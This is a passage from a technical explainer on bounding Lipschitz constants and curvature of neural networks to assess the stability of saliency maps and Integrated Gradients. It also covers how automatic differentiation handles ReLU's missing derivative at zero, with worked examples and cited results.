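On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, LipSDP came close to the true constant, but its running time grows quickly with the width of the network. In tests reported in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), it took 11 seconds on a three-layer network with 32 units in each hidden layer and 103 seconds with 64. With 128 units, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

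*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. The split helps most in deep networks. But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

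### Local constants

An explanation usually concerns one input, so the network's steepness far from that input is irrelevant. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a chosen region, such as all inputs within a small distance of a given image. Restricting the region also makes the constant easier to calculate, because many ReLU units are either always active or always inactive within it. These units have known slopes of 1 or 0, respectively, so only the slopes of the remaining units are uncertain.

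LipMIP, the method in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, represents each uncertain unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer solver. The answer is exact, but the running time can grow exponentially. *LipBaB* (2021) also finds exact constants. It splits the problem into two cases, with an uncertain unit active in one and inactive in the other, and repeats this until the bounds meet.

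Shi and colleagues give up exactness to handle larger networks. They work backwards from the output, and wherever an unknown slope multiplies a gradient, they enclose the product between two straight lines. This gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on each gradient entry over the whole region. If time allows, they tighten the limits by splitting uncertain units into cases, as LipBaB does.

They measure a change by its largest entry instead of its length. For a single output, the constant then limits the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the total of a saliency map. Their results include the following:

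| Network | Product of norms | Bound propagation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 32 units per hidden layer | 24.31 | 12.28 | 2 times |
| MNIST digits, three layers | 3,257 | 397 | 8 times |
| MNIST digits, four-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 5,459 | 15 times |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, six-layer convolutional | 365 million | 1.05 million | 350 times |
| TinyImageNet photographs, six-layer convolutional | 87 million | 25,096 | 3,500 times |

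For the smallest network, LipMIP found the exact Lipschitz constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 units per hidden layer, it had reached an upper bound of 103 after 1,000 seconds, looser than the bound of 33 from multiplying norms. Bound propagation with splitting gave a bound of 16.3 in 14 seconds.

The reductions in the table measure more than looseness, because the product of norms has to hold for every possible input, and a network may be less steep near the test images than elsewhere. The local bound is the relevant one for explaining those images, but it can still be too large to be useful. For example, a bound of 1.05 million allows a score to move by about 1,050 when every input changes by 0.001.

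On smaller problems, the limits can directly support an explanation. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income and varied one feature at a time over its full range. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the predicted confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours. They proved the same for years of education for 58 people and for age for 40. Such a proof covers every value of the feature while the others stay fixed, whereas a single gradient gives the direction of the effect at only one point.

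Avant and Morgansen computed guaranteed bounds on the local Lipschitz constant in 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, a deeper image classifier. Their definition of the constant is weaker because it compares the given input with others in the region, but not those others with each other. It still limits how far the output can move from its original value. For one digit image, their global bound guaranteed that no change smaller than 0.00051 could alter the predicted class. The local bound raised this threshold to 0.052, about 100 times as large.

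A lower bound helps show how loose an upper bound may be. Every observed gradient length is a lower bound on the constant, so sampling inputs near the image gives a range, together with the upper bound, that must contain the true value. The CLEVER method extrapolates from the sampled gradients to the likely maximum, but this is a statistical estimate and not a guarantee. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) calculates upper and lower bounds and gives conditions under which they equal the exact constant.

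In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues conclude that estimating Lipschitz constants still involves a trade-off. Multiplying norms takes little compute but gives a loose bound, sampling gives realistic estimates without a guarantee, and LipSDP and LipMIP give strong guarantees but take a lot of compute.

### Building networks with a constant of 1

Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training is easier than calculating it afterwards. If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation has slope at most 1, the product bound is 1 at any depth. Networks built this way are called 1-Lipschitz.

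Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, usually estimated by power iteration. This turns diag(2, 1) into diag(1, 0.5). The largest stretch is now 1, but the layer halves the second component of its input, and after ten such layers only 1/1,024 of that component remains. The network can therefore end up much flatter than the bound requires.

Orthogonal weights avoid this loss. If WᵀW is the identity matrix, then ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x, so the layer preserves every length. There are several ways to obtain such weights:

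- Parseval networks add a penalty during training for the difference between WᵀW and the identity. The penalty pulls the weights towards orthogonality but does not enforce it exactly.
- Björck orthogonalisation repeatedly corrects the matrix. In its simplest form, each step replaces W with W(I + (I − WᵀW)/2). A direction that W shrinks to 0.5 of its length goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps, while a direction with stretch 1 stays as it is.
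- The Cayley transform starts from any square matrix W, forms A = W − Wᵀ and calculates (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is exactly orthogonal. For convolutions, the calculation uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into separate matrix multiplications.

Even when the weights preserve the gradient's length, the activation can shrink it. Inactive ReLU units, for example, block part of the gradient at each layer. GroupSort avoids this by dividing a layer's units into groups and sorting the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass, so both keep their length.

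With groups of two, GroupSort outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair, so it can compute F directly with the identity matrix as first-layer weights and (1, 0) as output weights. All the norms are 1, so the product bound is 1 and matches the true constant, whereas the ReLU network for the same function had a bound of 3.20. The kink along x1 = x2 remains because the function has not changed.

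Smooth activations need adjusting if their slope exceeds 1. LipSwish, for example, divides SiLU by 1.1 and has an adjustable parameter that controls how sharply the curve bends. Residual connections also need rescaling, because adding a 1-Lipschitz layer's output to its input can give a Lipschitz constant of 2. Averaging the two instead keeps the constant at most 1.

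## When similar inputs must receive similar explanations

A function's gradient can change abruptly even when its Lipschitz constant is small. For example, the function f(x) = sin(kx)/k, where k is positive, has the derivative cos(kx). This always lies between −1 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every k. But the derivative is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = π/k. With k = 1,000, these inputs are about 0.003 apart and the output is 0 at both, yet increasing x slightly raises the output at x = 0 and lowers it at x = π/k.

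Reducing a function's Lipschitz constant does not stop its gradient from reversing between nearby inputs. The function 0.01 sin(kx)/k has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, but its derivative, 0.01 cos(kx), still reverses over a distance of π/k. Its second derivative, −0.01k sin(kx), grows with k and reaches 0.01k in absolute value. To keep the gradients at nearby inputs close together, the gradient itself must be Lipschitz. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that the second derivatives are bounded.

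### What bounded curvature guarantees

Suppose that the spectral norm of the Hessian H never exceeds M. On the straight line from x to x + d, the gradient at x + td changes at the rate H(x + td)d as t goes from 0 to 1. Adding up these changes gives

∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + td) d dt

The vector inside the integral is never longer than M‖d‖, so

‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ M‖d‖

The gradient therefore moves by at most the curvature bound times the distance.

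Integrating this bound along the line gives the earlier limit on the error of the linear approximation:

|f(x + d) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · d| ≤ (M/2)‖d‖²

Neither bound can be improved in general, because x² reaches both of them with M = 2.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders et al., 2020) uses the bound on the gradient to study attacks that slightly change an image so that the saliency map changes but the network's output stays almost the same. The paper bounds the change in the gradient by M times the length of any curve between the original and altered images, which is smallest for a straight line. It measures the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the bound is valid, but with n inputs it can be up to √n times larger.

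The bound M‖d‖ limits the absolute change in the gradient, so how tightly it constrains a saliency map depends on the gradient's length. If M‖d‖ is a tenth of that length, the gradient's direction turns by less than 6 degrees. If M‖d‖ is larger than that length, the bound allows the gradient to reverse. The order of two input features in the map cannot change if their scores differ by more than √2 M‖d‖.

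Distances can also be larger than they look. If values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by 0.005 is hard to see, but the change has a Euclidean length of 0.28.

### A single tanh unit

For f(x) = tanh(w · x), the gradient is (1 − tanh²(w · x))w. It always points along w, and only its length varies with the input. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a stability bound for any single unit of this kind. A step d changes w · x by at most ‖w‖‖d‖. If c is the activation's largest absolute second derivative, the slope then changes by at most c‖w‖‖d‖. The gradient is the slope times w, which brings in ‖w‖ once more:

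‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ c‖w‖²‖d‖

For tanh, c is about 0.770. If w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ = 5 and the curvature bound M is 19.2. A step of length 0.01 can change the gradient by at most 0.192, and the linear approximation is off by at most 0.001. The change in the gradient nearly reaches 0.192 when the step goes along w from a point where w · x = 0.66. The gradient has length 3.3 there, so it changes by about 6%.

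Doubling the weights doubles the unit's Lipschitz constant but quadruples its curvature bound. The same scaling explains the example of sin(kx)/k. The k inside the sine multiplies the slope bound by k and the curvature bound by k², so dividing by k leaves a slope bound of 1 and a curvature bound of k. Similarly, the scaled tanh unit tanh(kx)/k has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a curvature bound of 0.770k.

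Bhusal and colleagues also test a different kind of stability, comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output. A Lipschitz gradient does not guarantee this kind. For example, the function x1² + x2² has a Lipschitz gradient with M = 2, and its output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the explanation, which is the gradient, changes from (2, 0) at the first point to (0, 2) at the second.

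### The softplus version of the maximum

The smooth version of the maximum, F_β, has gradient (p, 1 − p), where p is the sigmoid of β(x1 − x2). With β = 10, two nearby inputs give:

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | 0.5698 | (0.550, 0.450) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | 0.5698 | (0.450, 0.550) |

Between these inputs, x1 − x2 falls by 0.04. The slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 = 2.5 per unit, so the first component of the gradient can change by at most 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1, and it changes by 0.0997.

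The Hessian bounds the change in the whole gradient. It equals βp(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). That matrix has spectral norm 2, and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so M = β/2 = 5. The inputs are 0.0283 apart, so the gradient can change by at most 0.1414. It changes by 0.1410.

The linear approximation does equally well. Starting from (0.51, 0.49), it predicts an output of 0.5678 at (0.49, 0.51). The error is 0.00199, just under the bound of (5/2) × 0.0283² = 0.002.

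Even so, the top-ranked input changes from x1 to x2. Their scores differ by only 0.1 at each point, less than the 0.2 needed to guarantee that the order stays the same. A Lipschitz gradient keeps the scores similar at nearby points, but the ranking can still change when inputs are nearly tied.

With β = 100, the first component falls from 0.88 to 0.12 between the same two inputs. The bound on the change is now 1, which rules nothing out because the component always lies between 0 and 1. Restoring the earlier bound of 0.1 would require inputs ten times closer together.

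### A curvature bound for whole networks

In a deeper network, the gradient is a product of weights and one activation slope per layer. Differentiating it again with the product rule gives one term for each layer. In the term for layer m, the slope at that layer becomes a second derivative times the rate at which the layer's input changes with the network's input.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound for a fully connected network with K layers, each consisting of a weight matrix followed by an activation. Let s be the activation's largest absolute slope, c its largest absolute second derivative and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm of a weight matrix. Then

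‖H‖_F ≤ Σ_m c s^(K+m−2) ‖W_1‖_F² ⋯ ‖W_m‖_F² ‖W_(m+1)‖_F ⋯ ‖W_K‖_F

where m runs from 1 to K. With one layer, this reduces to the bound c‖w‖² for a single unit.

- **Weight norms.** The norms up to layer m are squared because those weights affect both the gradient and how fast the slope at layer m changes. Weights after layer m only carry the result to the output, so their norms appear once.
- **Largest slope.** The slope s also appears twice for each layer before m and once for each layer after it. For tanh and softplus, s is 1 and has no effect.
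- **Largest second derivative.** Every term contains c once, so halving c halves the bound if the weights stay the same. For softplus, c is β/4.
- **Depth.** An extra layer adds a term to the sum and another weight norm to all the existing terms.

If every weight norm is 1 and the activation is tanh, the curvature bound is 0.770K, which grows linearly with the depth K. If every norm is 2, ten layers give a curvature bound of 1.6 million, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 1,024. Reducing all ten norms by 10% cuts the Lipschitz bound to 35% of its value and the largest term of the curvature bound to 12%. This is the theoretical case for using weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, to stabilise explanations.

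As with the sigmoid and tanh, different weights can cancel out a difference in β. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with β = 10 computes the same function as one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights and hidden biases are multiplied by ten and whose last-layer weights are divided by ten. Training could therefore undo the effect of a smaller β, although the weight norms in their experiments stayed nearly the same.

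### What remains of the bound for ReLU

ReLU's second derivative has no finite bound c, so Dombrowski and colleagues treat it as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with area 1. Because the spike's integral along a path is finite, the gradient jumps by a limited amount each time the path crosses a unit's kink.

Their theorem for ReLU considers two inputs x and y joined by a path along which the output stays constant. If the path crosses N kinks, then

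‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖² ≤ N ‖W_1‖_F² ⋯ ‖W_K‖_F²

This bound limits the size of the jumps and shows that smaller weights make them smaller, but it does not depend on the distance between x and y.

Similar inputs can have different gradients, as the exact maximum F(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) shows. The output stays at 0.51 along a path from (0.51, 0.49) through (0.51, 0.51) to (0.49, 0.51), but the path crosses a kink where the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of 1.41 in norm. The squared weight norms of the ReLU network for F are 4 and 3, which limit the change to at most √12, or 3.46. Both the change and the limit stay the same when the endpoints are 100 times closer together, at (0.5001, 0.4999) and (0.4999, 0.5001).

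No better proof could make the bound proportional to distance, because a gradient that jumps at a kink is not Lipschitz.

The theorem also adds little to the Lipschitz property. The product of the Frobenius norms bounds the length of every gradient, so two gradients differ by at most twice that product, however many kinks lie on the path between their inputs. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if the path crosses fewer than four kinks.

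### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients inherits stability from a Lipschitz gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for inputs in a box where input i ranges from a_i to b_i, with a fixed baseline x′. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant M and G_i is the largest absolute value of ∂f/∂x_i, then the attribution to input i is Lipschitz in x, with a constant of at most

G_i + (M/2)|a_i − b_i|

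The attribution is the difference x_i − x′_i times an average partial derivative, so it can change in two ways when x moves to y. The difference x_i − x′_i changes by at most ‖x − y‖, which contributes at most G_i‖x − y‖. The average also changes, because the path from the baseline now ends at y. Since both paths start at the same baseline, the points a fraction α along them are α‖x − y‖ apart, and their partial derivatives differ by at most Mα‖x − y‖. Averaging over α gives (M/2)‖x − y‖, and multiplying by the largest possible difference |a_i − b_i| gives the other term.

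For F_β with β = 10, baseline (0, 0) and inputs between 0 and 1, the constant is at most 1 + 5/2 = 3.5. The attribution to x1 can therefore change by at most 0.099 between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). It falls from 0.268 to 0.233, a change of 0.035. Multiplying the gradient at each input by x1, without averaging, would give a change of 0.060.

The bound can be loose even with one input variable. For tanh(x) between 0 and 5 with baseline 0, it gives a Lipschitz constant of 2.9. By completeness, the attribution equals tanh(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

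Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for all the attributions of a single unit together, replacing |a_i − b_i| with the distance from the input to the baseline. They call the dependence on this distance benign, but the distance can be large for images. A 32×32 colour image with every value at 0.5 is 27.7 from a black baseline, so the bound multiplies the curvature by almost 14.

Earlier researchers estimated how stable explanations were by sampling inputs around an image or searching the data for similar images. These tests can miss the worst case, whereas the theorem covers every pair of inputs in the box. But the theorem requires a Lipschitz gradient, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU or max units.

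### Are the bounds too large to be useful?

A correct curvature bound can still provide no information. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, the gradients at two inputs can differ by at most 2L, so the curvature bound M‖d‖ helps only when the inputs are less than 2L/M apart. For ten tanh layers of norm 2, the bounds on L and M give a distance of 0.0013. This distance shrinks with each added layer, because the bound on M grows roughly as the square of the bound on L.

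Measurements by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest how large the gap can be. They trained a softplus network with β = 10 and six weight layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. Without weight decay, the average weight norm was 30 and the average Hessian norm was about 504. Putting six norms of 30 into their formula, with no activation at the output, gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁶. The comparison is approximate, since the formula is for fully connected networks and theirs was convolutional, and an average Hessian norm can be far below the maximum. Still, a gap of 14 orders of magnitude makes the formula useless for judging how stable this network's explanations are. The formula can still be used to identify which quantities to reduce. With strong weight decay, the average weight norm fell to 4.8 and the average Hessian norm to 9.5.

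One way to tighten the bound is to avoid multiplying norms layer by layer. Sharifi and Fazlyab note that such products are especially loose for deep networks. Their formula also has one term per layer, but each term multiplies the squared Lipschitz constant of the whole subnetwork up to that layer by the activation's curvature and the output's sensitivity to the layer's units.

To bound the Lipschitz constant of a subnetwork, they split each activation into a linear part and a remainder. An activation with slope between 0 and 1 is half its input plus a remainder with slope between −1/2 and 1/2. For a network with two weight matrices, this gives

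L ≤ ½‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½‖W_2‖‖W_1‖

The product W_2 W_1 reflects how the layers align. In the earlier example with first-layer weights diag(2, 1) and output weights (0, 1), the product of the norms was 2 and the true constant was 1. Here W_2 W_1 = (0, 1), which has norm 1, so the new bound is 1.5.

The bound can also be restricted to a small region around the input. For example, a tanh unit whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a second derivative of at most 0.136 in absolute value, compared with 0.770 over all inputs. Sharifi and Fazlyab calculate the range of each unit's input over the region, then use the largest slope and curvature within that range.

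The softplus network for F_β, with β = 10, shows how much these refinements can help. The last column gives the resulting limit on how much the gradient can change between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51).

| Method | Curvature bound | Limit on gradient change |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 17.3 | 0.490 |
| Subnetwork Lipschitz constants | 8.5 | 0.241 |
| Separate curvature term for each hidden unit | 6.5 | 0.185 |
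| Separate terms, inputs between 0.49 and 0.51 | 5.01 | 0.142 |
| Exact curvature bound | 5 | 0.141 |

The method with separate terms keeps track of the sign of each output weight and the direction of each unit's input weights. Sharifi and Fazlyab give it only for networks with one hidden layer and use the method based on subnetworks for deeper networks.

They tested their bounds on random networks with two inputs, 32 units per hidden layer and depths from 2 to 8. The bounds were tighter than the layerwise products and took much less time to compute than those from the semidefinite method LipSDP. They also checked a tanh controller for a simulated quadrotor, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Their algorithm divides the possible inputs into regions until it can bound the output accurately enough in each. Adding gradient and curvature information to the Lipschitz bound reduced the number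 of regions from 4.89 million to 0.93 million. These tests show that curvature bounds are useful for small networks, but not that they are useful for large image classifiers.

A different reply is that typical networks may be much smoother than the worst case. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) studies wide tanh networks before training, when the weights are independent random numbers. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing the weights, each hidden weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2, so the product bound on the slope grows like 2^K for K hidden layers.

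However, a random matrix stretches only some directions by a factor of 2, and it leaves the length of a vector chosen independently of it almost unchanged. Each layer's weights are independent of the earlier layers' weights, and therefore of the direction in which those layers send a small change in the input. Dick and colleagues show that each layer stretches this change by a factor of about 1 + 1/K, apart from a small added term. Over K layers, these factors multiply to at most e, about 2.72.

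With high probability, their bound on the first derivatives does not grow with depth. Their bound on the mixed second derivatives, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j with i ≠ j, grows only in proportion to K. Both bounds hold for every input with values between 0 and 1.

These results do not yet guarantee that saliency maps are stable, because they leave out the repeated second derivatives ∂²f/∂x_i², the diagonal entries of the Hessian. Curvature can be large even when the mixed derivatives are zero everywhere, as in sin(kx1)/k + sin(kx2)/k, where it reaches k.

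The required width also grows at least as fast as K³n²(1 + ln n) for K hidden layers and n inputs, times an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, a network with ten hidden layers and 3,072 inputs would need about 85 billion units in each layer. Training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, so the independence argument does not apply to a trained network.

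## Whether the missing derivative at zero matters

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a saliency map of a ReLU network relies on a gradient that may not exist. This common complaint matters in practice only if an input lands on a kink and the software returns a misleading value there. Both can happen, but neither does for most inputs.

### How much of the input space lies on a kink

By Rademacher's theorem, the points where a Lipschitz function has no derivative form a set of zero volume, meaning that boxes with arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. For example, 1,000 squares with sides of 0.001 cover the diagonal of the unit square, and their total area is 0.001. Smaller squares reduce the total further.

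ReLU networks with finite weights are Lipschitz, so the theorem applies to them. For example, F(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) has kinks only on the line x1 = x2. In general, the kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat pieces with one dimension fewer than the input space. These pieces have zero volume, and a distribution with a density puts no probability on sets with zero volume, so an input drawn from one has zero probability of landing on a kink.

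However, the theorem does not guarantee that software computes the derivative correctly where it exists.

### What software returns at zero

Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which uses the chain rule to combine stored derivatives of elementary operations. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the libraries need a convention for that point. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use ReLU′(0) = 0 (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*). Simonyan and colleagues followed the same rule in their saliency maps.

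This convention can give a wrong answer even where the true derivative exists. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, write the function x in several equivalent ways. One of them is

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But if s is the value assigned to ReLU′(0), the chain rule at x = 0 gives s − (−s) = 2s, so the usual convention s = 0 returns 0 instead of the correct value 1.

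| Way of writing x | Chain rule at x = 0 | Returned with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2s | 0 |
| 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 10 − 18s | 10 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) | s² + s | 0 |

Setting s = 1/2 corrects the second and third rows, but the fourth then gives 3/4. That row needs s ≈ 0.618, so no single value works for every network.

The same error occurs in the ReLU network for the maximum,

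F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Near the point (1, 0), x1 is larger than x2, so F equals x1 and the true gradient is (1, 0). The software returns (1, −1), because the last two units both receive exactly zero and contribute nothing to the gradient it computes. A user would conclude that a small increase in x2 lowers the output, when it has no effect. The returned vector has length 1.41, although F has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

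### The Clarke subdifferential

The Clarke subdifferential extends the gradient to points where a Lipschitz function has a kink. At a point x, it contains every limit of gradients taken at points approaching x where the function is differentiable, and all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. For F at a point where x1 = x2, it contains every vector (p, 1 − p) with p between 0 and 1. Where the gradient exists and is continuous, the set contains only the gradient.

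Zero is a valid choice for the derivative of ReLU at 0, but combining valid choices can give a result outside the subdifferential. For example, the function x can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its subdifferential at 0 contains only 1, but software can return 0 because the convention treats both units as inactive there. The first unit is active just above zero and the second just below, so both are never inactive at any nearby input.

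Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks*, show the same failure in a network that approximates x² between −4 and 4. At some of its kinks, the computed slope does not lie between the slopes on either side.

Kakade and Lee choose a random direction and give each ReLU the slope it would have after a tiny step in that direction. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative at x = 0 should be 1. A step up gives the two ReLUs slopes of 1 and 0 with respect to their own inputs, and a step down gives them 0 and 1. The total derivative is 1 in both cases. With probability 1, the algorithm returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential, in at most six times the time needed to compute the function. This guarantee depends on how each library function defines its branches. ReLU must test whether x ≥ 0 rather than whether x³ ≥ 0, because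 x³ has slope zero at the boundary, so its slope can't be used to determine which branch a small step will enter.

### Why the computed gradient is right almost everywhere

In a ReLU network, the missing derivative at zero causes errors only on a set of inputs with zero volume. A simple argument for this is that errors occur only at kinks, and kinks have zero volume. That argument has a gap, because a unit can receive exactly zero throughout a whole region of inputs, for example when every unit feeding into it is inactive and its bias is zero.

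Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, show that missing derivatives matter for functions in general. They construct two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, whose composition has no derivative on half of the interval from 0 to 1. One of these functions is not Lipschitz. A composition of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, so Rademacher's theorem rules out this example for ReLU networks.

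Berner and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the computed input gradient equals the true one at almost every input, whatever slope s is assigned to the ReLU at zero. Let v(x) be the input to a ReLU unit, and consider the set of network inputs where v(x) = 0. If this set has zero volume, it can be ignored. If it has positive volume, the gradient of v is zero at almost every point in it, because v is constant on the set and almost every point has others from the set close by in all directions. The chain rule multiplies s by this zero gradient, so the choice of s makes no difference. Repeating the argument layer by layer proves the result for the whole network.

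Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for programs built from almost any function that libraries offer. They identify the square root as an exception, because TensorFlow and PyTorch return an infinite derivative for it at zero. The computed derivative of √(0 × x) is therefore "not a number" for every x, although the function is always zero and its true derivative is zero.

### What this means for Integrated Gradients

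Integrated Gradients uses a line of inputs, and a line has zero volume in two or more dimensions. The whole path can therefore lie on a kink. Take F at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Both inputs are equal along the entire path, and the attributions depend on how the programmer wrote the function:

| Way of writing F | Returned gradient on the path | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) | (0, 1) | 0 to x1, 1 to x2 |
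| x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) | (1, 0) | 1 to x1, 0 to x2 |
| Softplus version F_β, any β | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 to each |

Both ReLU versions attribute the correct total, 1, but they give all of it to different inputs.

That the total is still correct follows from a theorem by Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*. They define a conservative field as a set of candidate gradients at each point such that integrating them along any path gives the change in the function, whichever candidates one picks. They prove that automatic differentiation produces such fields, and that a conservative field equals the true gradient almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients on a ReLU network is therefore complete even on a path that lies entirely on kinks, provided the numerical sum is accurate, but how the total is divided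 among the inputs can be arbitrary.

*Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) describes a result that divides the input space into smooth pieces. On each piece, any candidate gradient differs from a Clarke element only in directions perpendicular to the piece. In the network for F, the returned gradient at (1, 0) was (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The error, (0, −1), is perpendicular to the line x2 = 0, where the two units receive zero, so the returned gradient correctly predicts the change in F along that line.

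### When inputs land on kinks

Real inputs often take exact values that would have probability zero if the inputs had a density. A black pixel is usually exactly 0, so a unit with no bias whose inputs are all black pixels receives exactly zero. For example, if the output is ReLU(x) for a pixel x between 0 and 1, brightening the pixel from x = 0 raises the output at rate 1, but the software returns a derivative of 0 there. A saliency map would therefore show the pixel as irrelevant. A non-zero bias moves the kink away from x = 0 and usually prevents the problem.

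The all-black image is also a common baseline for Integrated Gradients. In a plain ReLU network without biases, every unit receives zero at this baseline, so the software returns a zero gradient. Elsewhere on the path the gradient is constant, because scaling the input by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off. If a 20-step sum with equal steps uses the gradient at the start of each step, the first step contributes nothing and the sum loses 5% of the total attribution. Using the gradient at the middle or end of each step avoids the loss.

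Max pooling creates ties when neighbouring parts of an image are identical. In *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, Park, Chun and Lee (2024) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and found ties in 3.2% to 4.2% of the maximum operations in the first pooling layer, often between values from identical image patches. Such a tie makes no difference to the weight gradients, because identical patches give identical derivatives with respect to the weights. But it can affect a saliency map, because the library passes the derivative back to only one of the tied patches.

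Park and colleagues' main theorem supports the use of ReLU in training, but it does not extend to saliency maps because of this difference between weights and inputs. They prove that the computed weight gradient always belongs to the Clarke subdifferential if the network processes one example at a time and every unit with a kink has its own bias. Changing each bias separately can move every unit at zero to the side that the convention assumes. For ReLU(x + b1) − ReLU(−x + b2) at x = 0, making both biases slightly negative turns both units off. For an input gradient, only x can change, and any change in x turns one of the units on.

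### Numerical precision

Computers round numbers, which makes exact zeros more likely than in theory. Near 1, the spacing between representable numbers is about 0.001 at 16 bits, 10⁻⁷ at 32 bits and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 64 bits. When a unit adds terms that nearly cancel, a total smaller than this spacing can come out as exactly zero.

Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST digits with the same starting weights and the same data, but set ReLU′(0) to 0 in one and 1 in the other. In exact arithmetic, the two copies should almost surely stay identical. With 32-bit precision, their weights matched until iteration 65, when a unit received an input of exactly zero, and then suddenly separated. With 64-bit precision, the weights did not separate.

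They then drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a smaller network and checked whether the value chosen for ReLU′(0) changed the weight gradient for any mini-batch (a small group of training examples processed together).

| Precision | Weight draws with at least one affected mini-batch | Reported share of affected mini-batches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

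The 40% figure counts every weight draw for which at least one mini-batch in the whole dataset was affected. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if images are affected independently, 40% corresponds to an average of about 0.5 affected images per weight draw, or roughly one image in 100,000. The reported share of affected mini-batches at 32 bits is too low to be consistent with the 40%, which would require a share of at least 0.0007% even with one image per mini-batch. The event is rare by either figure, although Bertoin and colleagues found that it became more common in wider and deeper networks.

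These measurements concern weight gradients, but the same backward pass produces the input gradient, so a unit at exactly zero can affect both. For a single saliency map at 32-bit precision, the risk from rounding is small. At 16-bit precision it is worth checking, especially if the user computes many maps.

The choice of ReLU′(0) had a larger effect on training, where one early difference can change all later steps. Values more than about 0.1 from zero reduced the test accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The effect disappeared with batch normalisation. The usual value, 0, performed best overall.

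A differentiable activation alone cannot guarantee a correct computed gradient in finite precision. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that networks using rounded arithmetic can produce arbitrary output values together with arbitrary computed gradients. The result covers tanh, sigmoid and GELU as well as ReLU. It shows that such networks exist, but not that training tends to find them.

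### Sensitivities averaged over a dataset

Some methods measure an input's importance over a whole dataset instead of at one point. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures typically use the average squared derivative,

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

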